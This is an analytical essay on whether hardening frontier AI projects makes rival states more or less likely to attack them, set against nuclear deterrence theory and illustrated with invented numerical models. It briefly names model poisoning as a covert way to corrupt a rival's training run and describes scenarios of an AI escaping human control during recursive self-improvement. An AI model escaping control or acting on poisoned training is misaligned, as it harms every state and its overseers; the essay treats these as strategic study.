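# Whether Hardening AI Projects Stabilizes or Destabilizes Deterrence Between Rivals

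## What is a hardened AI project, and what is meant to deter it?

Hardening means making a facility or a project harder to destroy or disrupt. Armed forces harden missile silos and command bunkers, and some governments have built nuclear plants inside mountains. A state could also harden a frontier AI project, an effort to build AI systems more capable than any that exist. Deterrence theory, the study of how threats persuade others to hold back, usually holds that protecting nuclear forces makes war between rival states less likely. Hardening AI projects may have a different effect, because the best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers depends on each side's ability to wreck the other's project.

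### What there is to attack

A frontier project consists of specialised chips, the data centers that house them, electricity, cooling, skilled staff and the models themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes estimates of AI computing, counts a building or cluster of buildings as one AI data center if it has a common owner or operator and hardware specialised for AI. Its rule of thumb is that buildings in a cluster are less than 10 km apart. Companies may use the same site to run experiments, train new models and serve finished ones to customers.

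The largest sites use as much power as a city such as San Diego, which draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle first as of November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of capacity for computing hardware, followed by Colossus 2 with about 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene with about 824. These figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Roughly one in five such estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three is less certain than their approximate size. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest facilities go from empty land to operation in under two years.

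Chips packed this densely need a lot of power and water. A rack of them can use over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary processors, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, in which Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College treat data centers as military targets. Some of the larger sites use up to 5 million gallons of water a day. Operators keep backup generators for blackouts, but a site still depends on local power, water and data lines, so an attacker may be able to stop the computing without damaging the chips.

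Training an AI model produces a huge set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it behaves. Unlike a data center, the weights can be copied by anyone who has the file. Bombing a data center stops the owner from training the next model there or running the current one on that site's chips, but it does not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Stealing the weights gives the thief a working model but does not stop the owner's project.

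The dependence on giant sites may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread across many locations will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for work beyond the current frontier.

### What a rival fears

The fear is about superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes a dilemma in which superintelligence endangers rivals whether or not the state that builds it keeps control. A state that keeps control could use it to undermine its rivals' security. If the state loses control, the superintelligence could undermine the security of every state, including the one that built it.

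Rivals fear a builder who keeps control of its AI mostly because of what it could invent. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons so much faster than anyone else that it might even cancel out other countries' nuclear deterrents. Promises would do little to ease this fear. In their example, Russia would not be reassured if the United States said its system was only for peaceful use.

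They expect the decisive step to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. A project that reached this point might turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. A rapid move to a decisive capability before rivals can respond is called a breakout, a term used in nuclear policy for a dash to build a bomb. Hendrycks and Khoja also see a heightened risk of losing control during recursion, because humans would supervise very little of the work. They cite projections of months to years between recursion and superintelligence, while David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it could take days or weeks. If it took only days, a rival might have no time to respond.

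All of this is forecast, and some analysts doubt that either the United States or China could pull decisively ahead when the two are probably only months apart. But governments can act on mistaken fears as readily as on sound ones. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute the all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The state that is behind fears this most. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* uses China as its example of a country set to lose the race by most measures, since the United States has far more computing power and can easily slow its rival by restricting chip exports. A government in that position has to consider how it could act against the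 leader's project as well as how to speed up its own.

### Hardening, denial and prevention

Hardening against such a rival can take several forms. Burial puts the chips and their support equipment under enough rock or concrete to defeat bombs. Active defence means shooting down or jamming incoming aircraft, missiles and drones. Computer security keeps out intruders who might steal the weights or corrupt a training run. Spare capacity lets the work continue elsewhere after one site fails. Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, urge governments to spread data centers across more places and to stop treating their defence as a matter of cybersecurity alone. A project is survivable if it can keep working after an attack or recover quickly. With enough spare capacity, a project could be survivable even if every one of its buildings is easy to hit.

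There are two main kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it likely to fail. In Swan's example from *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, a thief will pass over a parked car for an easier target if it has cameras, an anti-theft device or nothing worth taking in the cabin. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return, whether or not the action succeeds, so a thief who gets away with the car may still go to prison. *Legacies Worth Considering* describes punishment as adding a penalty for defiance and denial as removing the benefit.

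An attack on a data center can serve as either punishment or denial. Data centers are costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. A Modern War Institute article interprets the Iranian drone strikes on three Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026 as partly intended to punish American companies. A state that bombed a data center to keep a rival from finishing an AI system would be practising denial.

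Strategists also distinguish attacks by their timing. A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, for example by bombing a half-built reactor that might yield weapons in five years. It launches a preemptive attack when it believes that its enemy is about to strike, for example by bombing an airfield where crews are fuelling planes for that night's raid. The choice of word matters because preemption has a much better standing in law and ethics.

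Writers on AI use "preemptive" and "preventive" loosely. Hendrycks and Khoja call the sabotage of AI projects "preemption", while the Center for AI Safety newsletter calls it "preventive sabotage". The newsletter's term is better, since an unfinished AI system is not an attack on anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja have a reason for theirs, though, because they think powerful states would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, and that pursuing dominance through it can be considered an act of war. They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation.

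### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The debate centres on a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. They use the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, for a situation in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

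They offer MAIM partly as a description of the current situation. They argue that something like it is already the default, without any treaty, because frontier projects are easy to damage and any great power would act to stop a rival from turning an AI lead into permanent superiority. Hendrycks and Khoja add that intelligence agencies and military cyber units need little excuse to spy on foreign AI work and prepare attacks on data centers, respectively, since this is their job even when the stakes are low. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which calls the same arrangement "Threat of Sabotage", describes it only as a possible default.

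The more cautious wording seems right. Agencies keep such preparations secret, so outsiders can hardly check the claim, and what they can see does not obviously support it. A reader commenting on the Center for AI Safety newsletter cites the writer Robert Wright's point that a rational adversary of the United States should already have been sabotaging American programmes, and asks what to make of the apparent absence of sabotage. The reader suggests that adversaries may expect to gain more by spying. If so, states may value a rival's project as something to steal from, at least for now.

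The threats themselves form a ladder of escalation, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building, where, and how far along it is.
2. Covert sabotage, which spoils the work without revealing who did it or even that anyone did. One method is model poisoning: a saboteur corrupts the training data or the model so that the finished system performs badly.
3. Overt cyberattack, which disables the computing or the systems that support it, and which the victim will notice.
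4. Physical strikes on data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* puts the destruction of chip supply chains at this level too.
5. Wider hostilities, in which the conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

MAIM's authors treat physical attack as a last resort, as *Against racing to AGI* notes. They would much rather that nobody climbed the ladder at all. If a government expects sabotage, it may police its own companies and avoid the most provocative kinds of development, and then the threat has done its work without an attack. For this to be stable, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, each side must be able to see enough of the other's project and be able to damage it. (Critics doubt the seeing: AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* carries that objection in its title.)

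MAIM is also a policy, intended to make the default less dangerous. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states tell one another the steps of their escalation ladders, open data centers to some form of verification, and build them far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. It also advises against hardening that a rival could take for a drastic escalation. This advice cannot rule out all protection, because the paper also asks companies to guard model weights like classified intelligence, to keep them from terrorists. Security that stops a terrorist from copying the weights may well also hinder a foreign agency that wants to corrupt them.

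The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition in which neither side dares to attack first because the other could still destroy it in return. MAD deters by threatening punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM works mainly by denial, with the attack coming while the rival is still building. Hendrycks and Khoja say explicitly that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or on the victim knowing who was responsible, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear development. They also ask less of it than nuclear strategists ask of MAD, since it has to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

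Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected to relying on denial because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival has wrecked, so a determined government might as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined government would have to divert money into protection, and that threats tied to particular methods, especially recursion, could still push it towards safer ones.

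Hardening therefore affects deterrence differently for nuclear weapons and AI projects. A missile submarine that an enemy cannot find preserves the threat of retaliation, which gives the enemy little reason to start a war, and the submarine does nothing more unless someone attacks. An AI project that rivals cannot sabotage keeps advancing toward what they fear, because hardening has removed the threat that was supposed to restrain it. While the project is still being hardened, rivals also have a shrinking period in which an attack can succeed.

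*Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM-style deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". Frelinger and Mueller expect nearly the opposite. Their strategy draws on the developments that stabilized the superpowers' nuclear rivalry, and aims to deter conflict by making the American AI ecosystem more resilient. If they are right, a rival that sees it cannot stop the work by force will leave it alone. But the rival might instead foresee the hardening and attack while an attack could still succeed.

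## Why do survivable nuclear forces discourage a first strike?

In the 1950s many Western politicians and commentators believed that nuclear weapons had more or less abolished war between the great powers, because each side could destroy the other and so neither would dare to start one. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, called this belief wrong and dangerous in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He distinguished the ability to strike first from the ability to strike back after being attacked. An enemy planning a surprise attack will aim it at the bombers and missiles that could hit back, so the weapons that deter him are the ones he expects to survive the attack.

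Wohlstetter applied this to a claim by the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter even a Soviet Union with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the ten bombers stood at ten separate bases, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack. Simply buying more bombers would have cost the defender far more than destroying them would cost the attacker. By his figures, a squadron of heavy bombers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile costing about $16 million could destroy it if it had no other protection. Even after he allowed for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

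Surviving the attack was also only one of six requirements for retaliation. A retaliatory force had to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past its defences, and destroy targets that might themselves be sheltered.

### Why vulnerable weapons tempt both sides

Vulnerable nuclear weapons give both sides a reason to strike first. An attacker might disarm its enemy with one blow, and the owner of the weapons may have to use them in a crisis or lose them, which its enemy knows. Wohlstetter saw this danger in the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States planned to base in Europe. He doubted they could retaliate, because they would be so close to the Soviet Union and have so little warning of an attack. They could still hit Soviet forces by surprise, though, and Soviet planners might conclude that this was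 their purpose. He thought missiles like these could provoke a war instead of deterring one. If each country could destroy the other's forces with an opening blow, he wrote, the two would be like gunfighters in a Western, for whom waiting is extraordinarily risky.

Thomas Schelling, an economist strongly influenced by Wohlstetter's paper, tried to work out how far fear alone could drive two sides to war. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines a man who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, perhaps in self-defence.

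His model of this comes from an earlier RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). Each side receives a value of 1 if nobody attacks and 0 if both attack. A side that attacks a passive enemy gains *h*, and the enemy loses *h*. Both sides know there is a probability *P* that the other will attack when it should not, through irrationality, error or a real preference for war. On average, holding back is then worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. Attacking is worth (1 − *P*)*h*, since an attacker gets nothing if the enemy attacks too. Holding back is better as long as *P* is less than 1 − *h*.

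With *h* at 0.5, two sides will keep the peace if each thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will attack senselessly. If each thinks the chance is 80%, both will attack, even though both would have preferred peace. Making forces survivable lowers *h* because a surprise attack gains less. If *h* falls to 0.1, attacking isn't worthwhile even at an 80% perceived chance of a senseless attack.

Schelling asked whether the fear of a surprise attack grows as each side worries about what the other thinks it is thinking. He found that it does not between two calculating players. Either the basic fear is large enough to cause an attack or it is not, and further layers of suspicion change nothing. Fear spirals only if each side becomes more likely to shoot as it grows more nervous. He found a similar spiral when rivals respond to each other by making their warning systems more sensitive, which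 also makes a war by false alarm more likely. This seems closer to how armed forces behave in a crisis than the model of two calculating players.

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defines first-strike stability as a situation in which neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. It measures this by comparing how badly a superpower would fare if it struck first with how badly it might fare if it waited and was struck. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) calls this narrower idea crisis stability and distinguishes it from looser uses of "strategic stability", which cover the absence of any armed conflict between nuclear powers, or even harmonious relations. Two countries can therefore have first-strike stability even if they are bitter enemies.

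### An exchange of missiles

Suppose that two countries each have 100 missiles in 100 underground silos, and that each missile carries two warheads that can hit different targets. One country fires 50 missiles, sending one warhead to each of the enemy's silos. If each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its silo, the victim keeps 20 missiles and the attacker still has 50, a lead of more than two to one. If the victim has strengthened its silos so that the chance is only 20%, it keeps 80 missiles to the attacker's 50, because the attacker has used 50 missiles to destroy 20.

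The attacker can also fire its remaining missiles. If the victim's silos are weak, a second salvo like the first would cut its 20 surviving missiles to about 4. The owner of weak silos therefore has good reason to launch as soon as radar shows an attack coming, even though radar sometimes gives false alarms. With strong silos, a second salvo would leave the victim with 64 missiles and the attacker with none. An owner who expects that result can wait to find out whether the alarm is real.

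Much of the danger here comes from putting two warheads on each missile. If each missile carried only one, the attacker would have to fire all 100 of its missiles to cover 100 silos. Even if 80% of them destroyed their targets, the attacker would have no missiles left, while the other side would still have 20.

A lead in missiles does not protect a government from retaliation, however. The 20 missiles that survive in weak silos carry 40 warheads, enough to devastate dozens of cities, and a government might well decide that no lead was worth that. Schelling asked how many missiles had to survive for the threat of retaliation to deter an attack. His illustration assumes that 100 are enough and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. An attacker then needs just over 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to below 100, but more than 800 against a force of 400,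 and more than 2,400 against a force of 800. Disarmament could therefore make a first strike easier if it left both sides with a few exposed missiles. Kent and colleagues likewise found that cuts alone might reduce stability, because the types of weapons and the way they are based matter more than the total.

### Silos, submarines and mobile launchers

A silo protects a missile by forcing the attacker to be accurate. An aiming error of two or three miles hardly matters against a large city, as Schelling pointed out, but it may take several missiles to get one close enough to a deep concrete shelter. Spacing the silos apart also prevents one bomb from destroying two missiles. Wohlstetter expected the Minuteman, a small missile that could stand ready in dispersed shelters, to survive an attack well. But an enemy can locate a silo. Schelling foresaw that sufficiently accurate missiles would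 make concrete either useless or extremely expensive as protection, and that owners would then have to move or hide their weapons.

Schelling thought the United States should search hard for a method of detecting submarines, in case the Soviet Union found one first, while hoping that no such method existed. He even doubted that Americans should want to be the only ones with undetectable submarines, because Soviet leaders would have less reason to attack in a panic if they felt sure that their own force would survive.

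Trucks can give missiles on land some of the same protection, but Wohlstetter worried about moving nuclear weapons on European roads. Scattered and moving weapons are harder to control, an accident could happen anywhere, and the governments concerned would be held responsible. With submarines, an enemy might jam their communications or destroy the headquarters that was supposed to send the order to fire. He accepted that alertness, dispersal and mobility made a deliberate attack less likely but somewhat increased the risk of an accidental war. Where possible, he wanted procedures that reduced both dangers. For example, American bombers could take off on a doubtful warning but had to turn back unless they received a further order to continue.

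### Protecting weapons and protecting cities

Schelling argued that this kind of deterrence needs safe weapons and exposed people, so not everything that protects against nuclear attack makes war less likely. He compared it to the old practice of exchanging hostages to guarantee a promise. Each side leaves its population within the other's reach. A country that could defend its cities would be taking back the hostages that guarantee its promise not to strike first.

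Even a poor defence might protect a country from retaliation if its first strike has already destroyed most of the victim's warheads. In the missile example, suppose the attacker has interceptors that can stop 35 warheads. They would be nearly useless against an all-out attack by 200 warheads. But after a successful strike on weak silos, the victim has only 40 warheads left, and 5 would get through. Strong silos remove this advantage, since the victim would keep 160 warheads and 125 would get through.

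Shelters for people weaken retaliation in the same way. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could destroy half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000. If the city had shelters that could withstand 100 pounds per square inch, the attacker would need about 60 weapons, and if the shelters were deep in rock, perhaps more than a thousand. He still wanted some defence of cities because deterrence might fail by accident, and he thought that such a defence could raise the number of survivors from 50 million to 120 million. This is a serious objection to the theory of mutual vulnerability, and it is hard to answer.

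In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, which largely followed this distinction. As Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* explains, each country could defend its capital and one field of long-range missiles, at sites at least 1,300 kilometres apart, but could not build a nationwide defence. Each side's retaliatory missiles could still reach the other's territory. The two governments later reduced the allowance to one site each. Allowing each country to defend a missile field fits the theory better than allowing it to defend its capital, although the order to retaliate would probably come from the capital.

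The US Department of State also justified the treaty on the grounds that limiting defences would help to curb competition in offensive weapons. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, had made both arguments in 1967, when he proposed a treaty to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. Wikipedia's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* reports that he warned Kosygin that missile defence might provoke a first strike against the country building it, and that Kosygin rejected this reasoning. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

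### Did the superpowers accept it?

Richard Nixon, who signed the treaty for the United States, was unconvinced too. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay on Schelling's ideas, points out that he wanted nuclear superiority and did not believe the core of the stability argument. After 1972 both governments kept to the limits on numbers but spent heavily on better weapons. The Americans invested in missiles such as the MX and Trident D-5, whose accuracy made them more useful against Soviet forces.

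Alliances were part of the reason the United States did not fully accept mutual vulnerability. It was easy to believe that the United States would retaliate for a nuclear attack on itself, but much harder to believe that it would start a nuclear war to stop Soviet tanks in West Germany, unless it had some hope of destroying Soviet missiles first. Fully accepting mutual vulnerability would have weakened the promise that held the alliance together, and might have led West Germany to seek its own bomb.

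The essay also disputes the theory's historical basis. Strategists of the 1950s drew on Pearl Harbor and the outbreak of war in 1914, which they tended to blame on surprise and military timetables. Historians now put more weight on the political quarrels that had made both wars likely. Relations between the superpowers improved in 1963, when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, and deteriorated in the years after the treaty was supposed to have stabilized them. If the Soviet missile defence was as ineffective as most American experts thought, the United States might have done better to let Moscow waste money on it.

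Some of this weakens strategic stability as a guide to foreign policy, but not the narrower claim that survivable forces discourage a first strike. First-strike stability requires only that leaders expect a first strike to go badly, whether or not they like being vulnerable or know Schelling's theory. Writing sixteen years after the treaty, Kent and colleagues found no undue degree of first-strike instability in American and Soviet forces, despite the new weapons. Wohlstetter also considered attacks that grow out of a crisis. He thought Soviet leaders might see a first strike as the smaller risk if they were losing a war elsewhere, facing revolt in their satellite states or expecting an American attack. The ineffective missile defence was dangerous because it might work against the few missiles left after a first strike.

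The point about allies is harder to answer, because a government that wants its nuclear weapons to do more than deter an attack on itself has a lasting reason to threaten the other side's retaliatory force. Even a survivable weapon can cause alarm if it seems meant for more than deterring such an attack. The Soviet SS-20 missile was mobile, a feature the Americans had called stabilizing during the treaty negotiations, but its deployment against Western Europe helped cause one of the last major crises of the Cold War.

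### How far an AI project fits the theory

The case for survivable forces depends heavily on their use in retaliation. A missile in a strong silo can be used to strike back at an attacker, but a data center cannot. If a rival bombed a data center, retaliation would come from existing missiles, aircraft or cyber units, and burying the data center would not make most of them any safer. The main exception is computing that armed forces rely on to detect attacks or direct weapons. Protecting that would help preserve the ability to retaliate, so Wohlstetter's argument would apply to it with little change.

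A missile is also finished, so an enemy loses little by waiting to attack it. Schelling built this assumption into his model by giving peace the highest value for both sides. He noted that if a side could always win by surprise and valued winning above peace, so that *h* was greater than 1, it would do better to attack however little it feared the enemy. A government that expects to lose its security once a rival's AI project succeeds may be close to that position, because each month of peace brings the loss nearer. Schelling's assumption fits existing AI models better, because a rival already lives with what they can do and fears the models that will follow.

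A retaliatory force is stabilizing only if it cannot also disarm the enemy. Schelling's ideal weapon was well hidden and hugely destructive, but too inaccurate to hit a protected missile, so its owner would gain nothing by using it first. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a response to Wohlstetter's work of the same title, agreed that only weapons that survive an attack can deter one, and concluded that American strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal". But a force that would still be overwhelming after an attack might well be able to disarm the enemy by striking first.

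Superintelligence that could cancel out nuclear deterrents, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, would make this problem extreme. A hardened project to build it would then resemble a nationwide missile defence more than a submarine, a parallel that MAIM's proponents also draw. If advanced AI brings large but not decisive advantages, a rival has much less reason to attack, but the project is then closer to a valuable factory than to a deterrent.

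Protecting both rivals' AI projects would not necessarily help in the way Schelling thought it helped for both sides to have missile submarines. Missile forces deter each other for as long as they stay hidden, but protecting AI projects lets both continue, and each side still has to worry that the other will finish first.

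## Why might protecting an AI project provoke an attack?

Imagine that a state is training the world's most capable AI system in a large data center above ground, and that a rival could cripple the site with missiles or a cyberattack. The rival dislikes the project but leaves it alone. Then satellite pictures show that the owner is digging tunnels into a nearby mountain. The argument that this could lead to an attack goes as follows:

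1. The rival has tolerated the project because it could still stop the work later, if the owner seemed to be attempting a breakout.
2. When the chips are inside the mountain, the rival will lose that option.
3. The owner can promise never to attempt a breakout, but nobody will be able to hold it to the promise once the site is safe.
4. The rival therefore compares the cost of attacking now with the cost of being unable to attack later.
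5. If a breakout looks likely enough and harmful enough, the rival attacks before the owner finishes the tunnels.

Ehud Barak made a similar argument about Iran's nuclear programme when he was Israel's defence minister. The argument does not depend on anyone being aggressive or irrational. The owner may be digging only because it fears an attack, and the rival may even think this is the most likely explanation.

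### Why the owner's promise is not enough

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives two main reasons why they sometimes fail to. Governments may misjudge each other, because each has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength and its willingness to fight. Or they may understand each other perfectly and still be unable to make a deal, because no higher authority can force either of them to keep it. Political scientists call this inability to make a binding promise a commitment problem.

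*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) builds on Fearon's work to show how a shift in power can cause a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 a year. A war would destroy a fifth of its value, leaving the winner with 80 a year. One state is declining, so it would have a 60% chance of winning a war this year but only 30% from next year on.

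If the two states fight now, the declining state can expect an average of 48 a year and the rising state 32. Both would do better to share the territory equally and get 50 each. But from next year the rising state could expect 56 from a war, so it would accept no less than 56, leaving the declining state with 44 at most. If the declining state foresees this and cares about the long run, it will fight now for 48.

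In general, the declining state fights if Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, where Δ is the rise in the other side's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the territory's value that a war would destroy. In the example, Δ is 0.3 and *d* is 0.2, so the state fights because 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2. If the rising state's chance went up by only 20 percentage points, the result would be 0.16 and the two could keep the peace.

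The shift also has to be fast. When power moves slowly, the rising state can appease its opponent a little at a time. Powell considers states bargaining over something that is itself a source of military strength, such as the Golan Heights. Small concessions need not lead to war as long as each one changes the balance only slightly, but giving up a mountain pass might change it all at once.

Letting a rival finish a bunker may be a concession of that sort. Each extra metre of rock could make little difference until the roof is too thick for the largest available bomb. If so, a project that will become immune on a predictable date is probably more provocative than one whose protection improves a little every year.

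The owner could offer the rival concessions in return for not attacking. In Powell's model, a rising state can hand over everything it has today, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less tomorrow than it could then get by fighting. For an AI project, this favours concessions that the owner cannot take back, such as chips or a copy of the current model, delivered before the bunker is ready. A promise to share whatever the finished project invents would be much less effective.

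*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's ideas to AI and suggests that rivals can usually compromise even over a prize they cannot divide, if only by drawing lots. Powell agrees that such bargains exist, but points out that states cannot commit to honouring them. For example, a government that lost a draw for superintelligence would have to let the winner build it.

### An illustrative model of the closing window

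The numbers in this model are invented only to illustrate the argument. The rival would lose 100 if a breakout succeeded. It would lose 20 by attacking, through retaliation, lost trade and the anger of other countries. An attack today has an 80% chance of ending the threat for good. The rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the owner intends a breakout.

If the rival attacks now, it is certain to lose the 20. There is also a 6% chance that the owner intends a breakout and the attack fails to stop it, which adds an expected loss of 6, for a total of 26.

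Now suppose the rival waits and the site stays exposed. If the rival can count on noticing a breakout in time, it has to attack only in the 30% of cases where the owner attempts one. In each of those cases, it loses 20 from the attack itself and another 20 from the chance that the attack fails. Its expected loss is 30% of 40, or 12, so waiting is much better. MAIM is meant to preserve a situation like this one.

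Hardening an AI project increases the loss a rival can expect if it waits to attack. If later attacks would be useless, waiting carries a 30% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 30, and the rival does slightly better to attack now. If later attacks would work half the time, the expected loss from waiting is 21 and the rival holds off. Attacking now and waiting have equal expected losses when later attacks would work a third of the time, so partial protection need not provoke an attack.

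| Situation | Cost of attacking now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The site will stay exposed | 26 | 12 |
| Hardening has begun, and later attacks will work half the time | 26 | 21 |
| Hardening has begun, and later attacks will be useless | 26 | 30 |
| Hardening is complete, and attacks are useless | 50 | 30 |

The danger lasts only until the owner finishes hardening the site. Once the site is immune, an attack prevents nothing, so the rival loses 50 by attacking, including 20 from the attack itself, and 30 by waiting. This fits Fearon's finding that an advantage for the first attacker narrows the range of bargains both sides would keep, while an advantage for the defender widens it. A finished bunker gives the defender an advantage and should make peace easier to keep. But Fearon's calculation compares each side's odds of winning by attacking and by defending at a single moment, so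 it doesn't capture the danger of an unfinished bunker, which arises because those odds are about to change.

The rival is still worse off, since its expected loss has risen from 12 to 30. It leaves the finished site alone only because an attack would not help.

The margin in favour of attacking is thin. Attacking now beats losing the option to attack only if the loss from attacking is less than the chance of a breakout, times the chance that the attack works, times the loss from a breakout. Here the loss from attacking is 20 and the product is 24. If the rival put the chance of a breakout below 25%, it would wait. The model also keeps that chance fixed, although the rival might well become more suspicious when it sees the digging.

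The result depends heavily on assuming that a successful attack ends the threat for good. An owner with copies of the weights could rebuild, probably within two years. If a successful attack prevented only half of the loss, the rival would lose 38 by attacking now and 30 by waiting, so it would wait even as its chance to attack was running out.

If the site stays exposed, waiting is still slightly better for the rival than attacking, even if the rival would see only one in four breakouts coming. Poor intelligence therefore weakens the case for waiting but doesn't eliminate it, at least with these numbers.

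Better information would not always calm the rival either. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer.

That may be right if openness shows that the owner is harmless. In the model, inspections that lowered the chance of a breakout to 10% would remove the reason to attack. But if they raised it to 60%, the rival would lose 60 by waiting until the bunker is ready and only 32 by attacking now. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted and moved towards war as it became convinced that it could not satisfy him.

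### When both sides have nuclear weapons

If attacking a nuclear power carried a serious risk of nuclear war, the loss from the attack itself would be far greater than 20. If that loss is 60, the rival's total loss from attacking during the closing window is 66. Its loss from waiting is still 30, so it waits. At the same odds, it would attack only if it thought a breakout would be more than four times as harmful to it as the attack. Powell's condition leads to a similar conclusion. If a war would destroy half or more of what the two sides are fighting over, no shift in power is large enough to make war worthwhile.

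Sabotage may be harder to deter than bombing, because it is easier to deny and less likely to lead to war. Suppose a cyberattack would bring the rival a loss of only 5 and have a 40% chance of ending the threat. The rival's expected loss from attacking now would be 23. If the site stays exposed, the expected loss from waiting is 19.5, so the rival waits. If better security will soon make cyberattacks useless, the expected loss from waiting is 30, so the rival attacks. Nuclear weapons might therefore deter a rival from bombing a half-protected data center but not from trying to corrupt the training run.

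Perhaps the biggest disagreement is over how bad a breakout would be for a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon himself doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that it would not provide a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons in one strike, or a perfect defence against them. Either task would be enormously complex and impossible to test under real conditions, and the enemy could use decoys or other means of delivery. A country far behind in AI could therefore still deter an invasion. Leaders who believe this have much less reason to risk a war by attacking a rival's data center.

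But Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders expect of AGI, whether or not they are right. A government might attack because it feared that its rival was about to gain the ability to disarm it, even if that was technically impossible. Mueller also says that hardening, concealment and resilience can avert attacks by making them look unlikely to succeed. An unfinished bunker would have this effect only if it already offered a good deal of protection.

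### Do strategists think this way?

Some American analysts now openly discuss attacking AI projects. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes considers what the United States might do if China had developed AGI or was about to. He raises the possibility of military strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI system, including preventive strikes before the system exists.

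In the passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes thinks that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and describes attacks with missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option. The CNAS report recommends that the government run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene, although the headline makes this sound like advice to bomb China.

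Stokes focuses on a surprise Chinese breakthrough and does not claim that a Chinese bunker would trigger an attack, so the report is only indirect evidence for the closing-window argument. But it shows that a former White House official regards preventive war against a nuclear power as something to plan for.

The report also gives reasons for restraint. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which might prove unworkable. If this halved the loss in the model to 50, the expected loss would be 23 from attacking during the closing window and only 15 from waiting. Stokes adds that AGI may not arrive at a clear moment that outsiders could observe, which would make it hard to know when to intervene.

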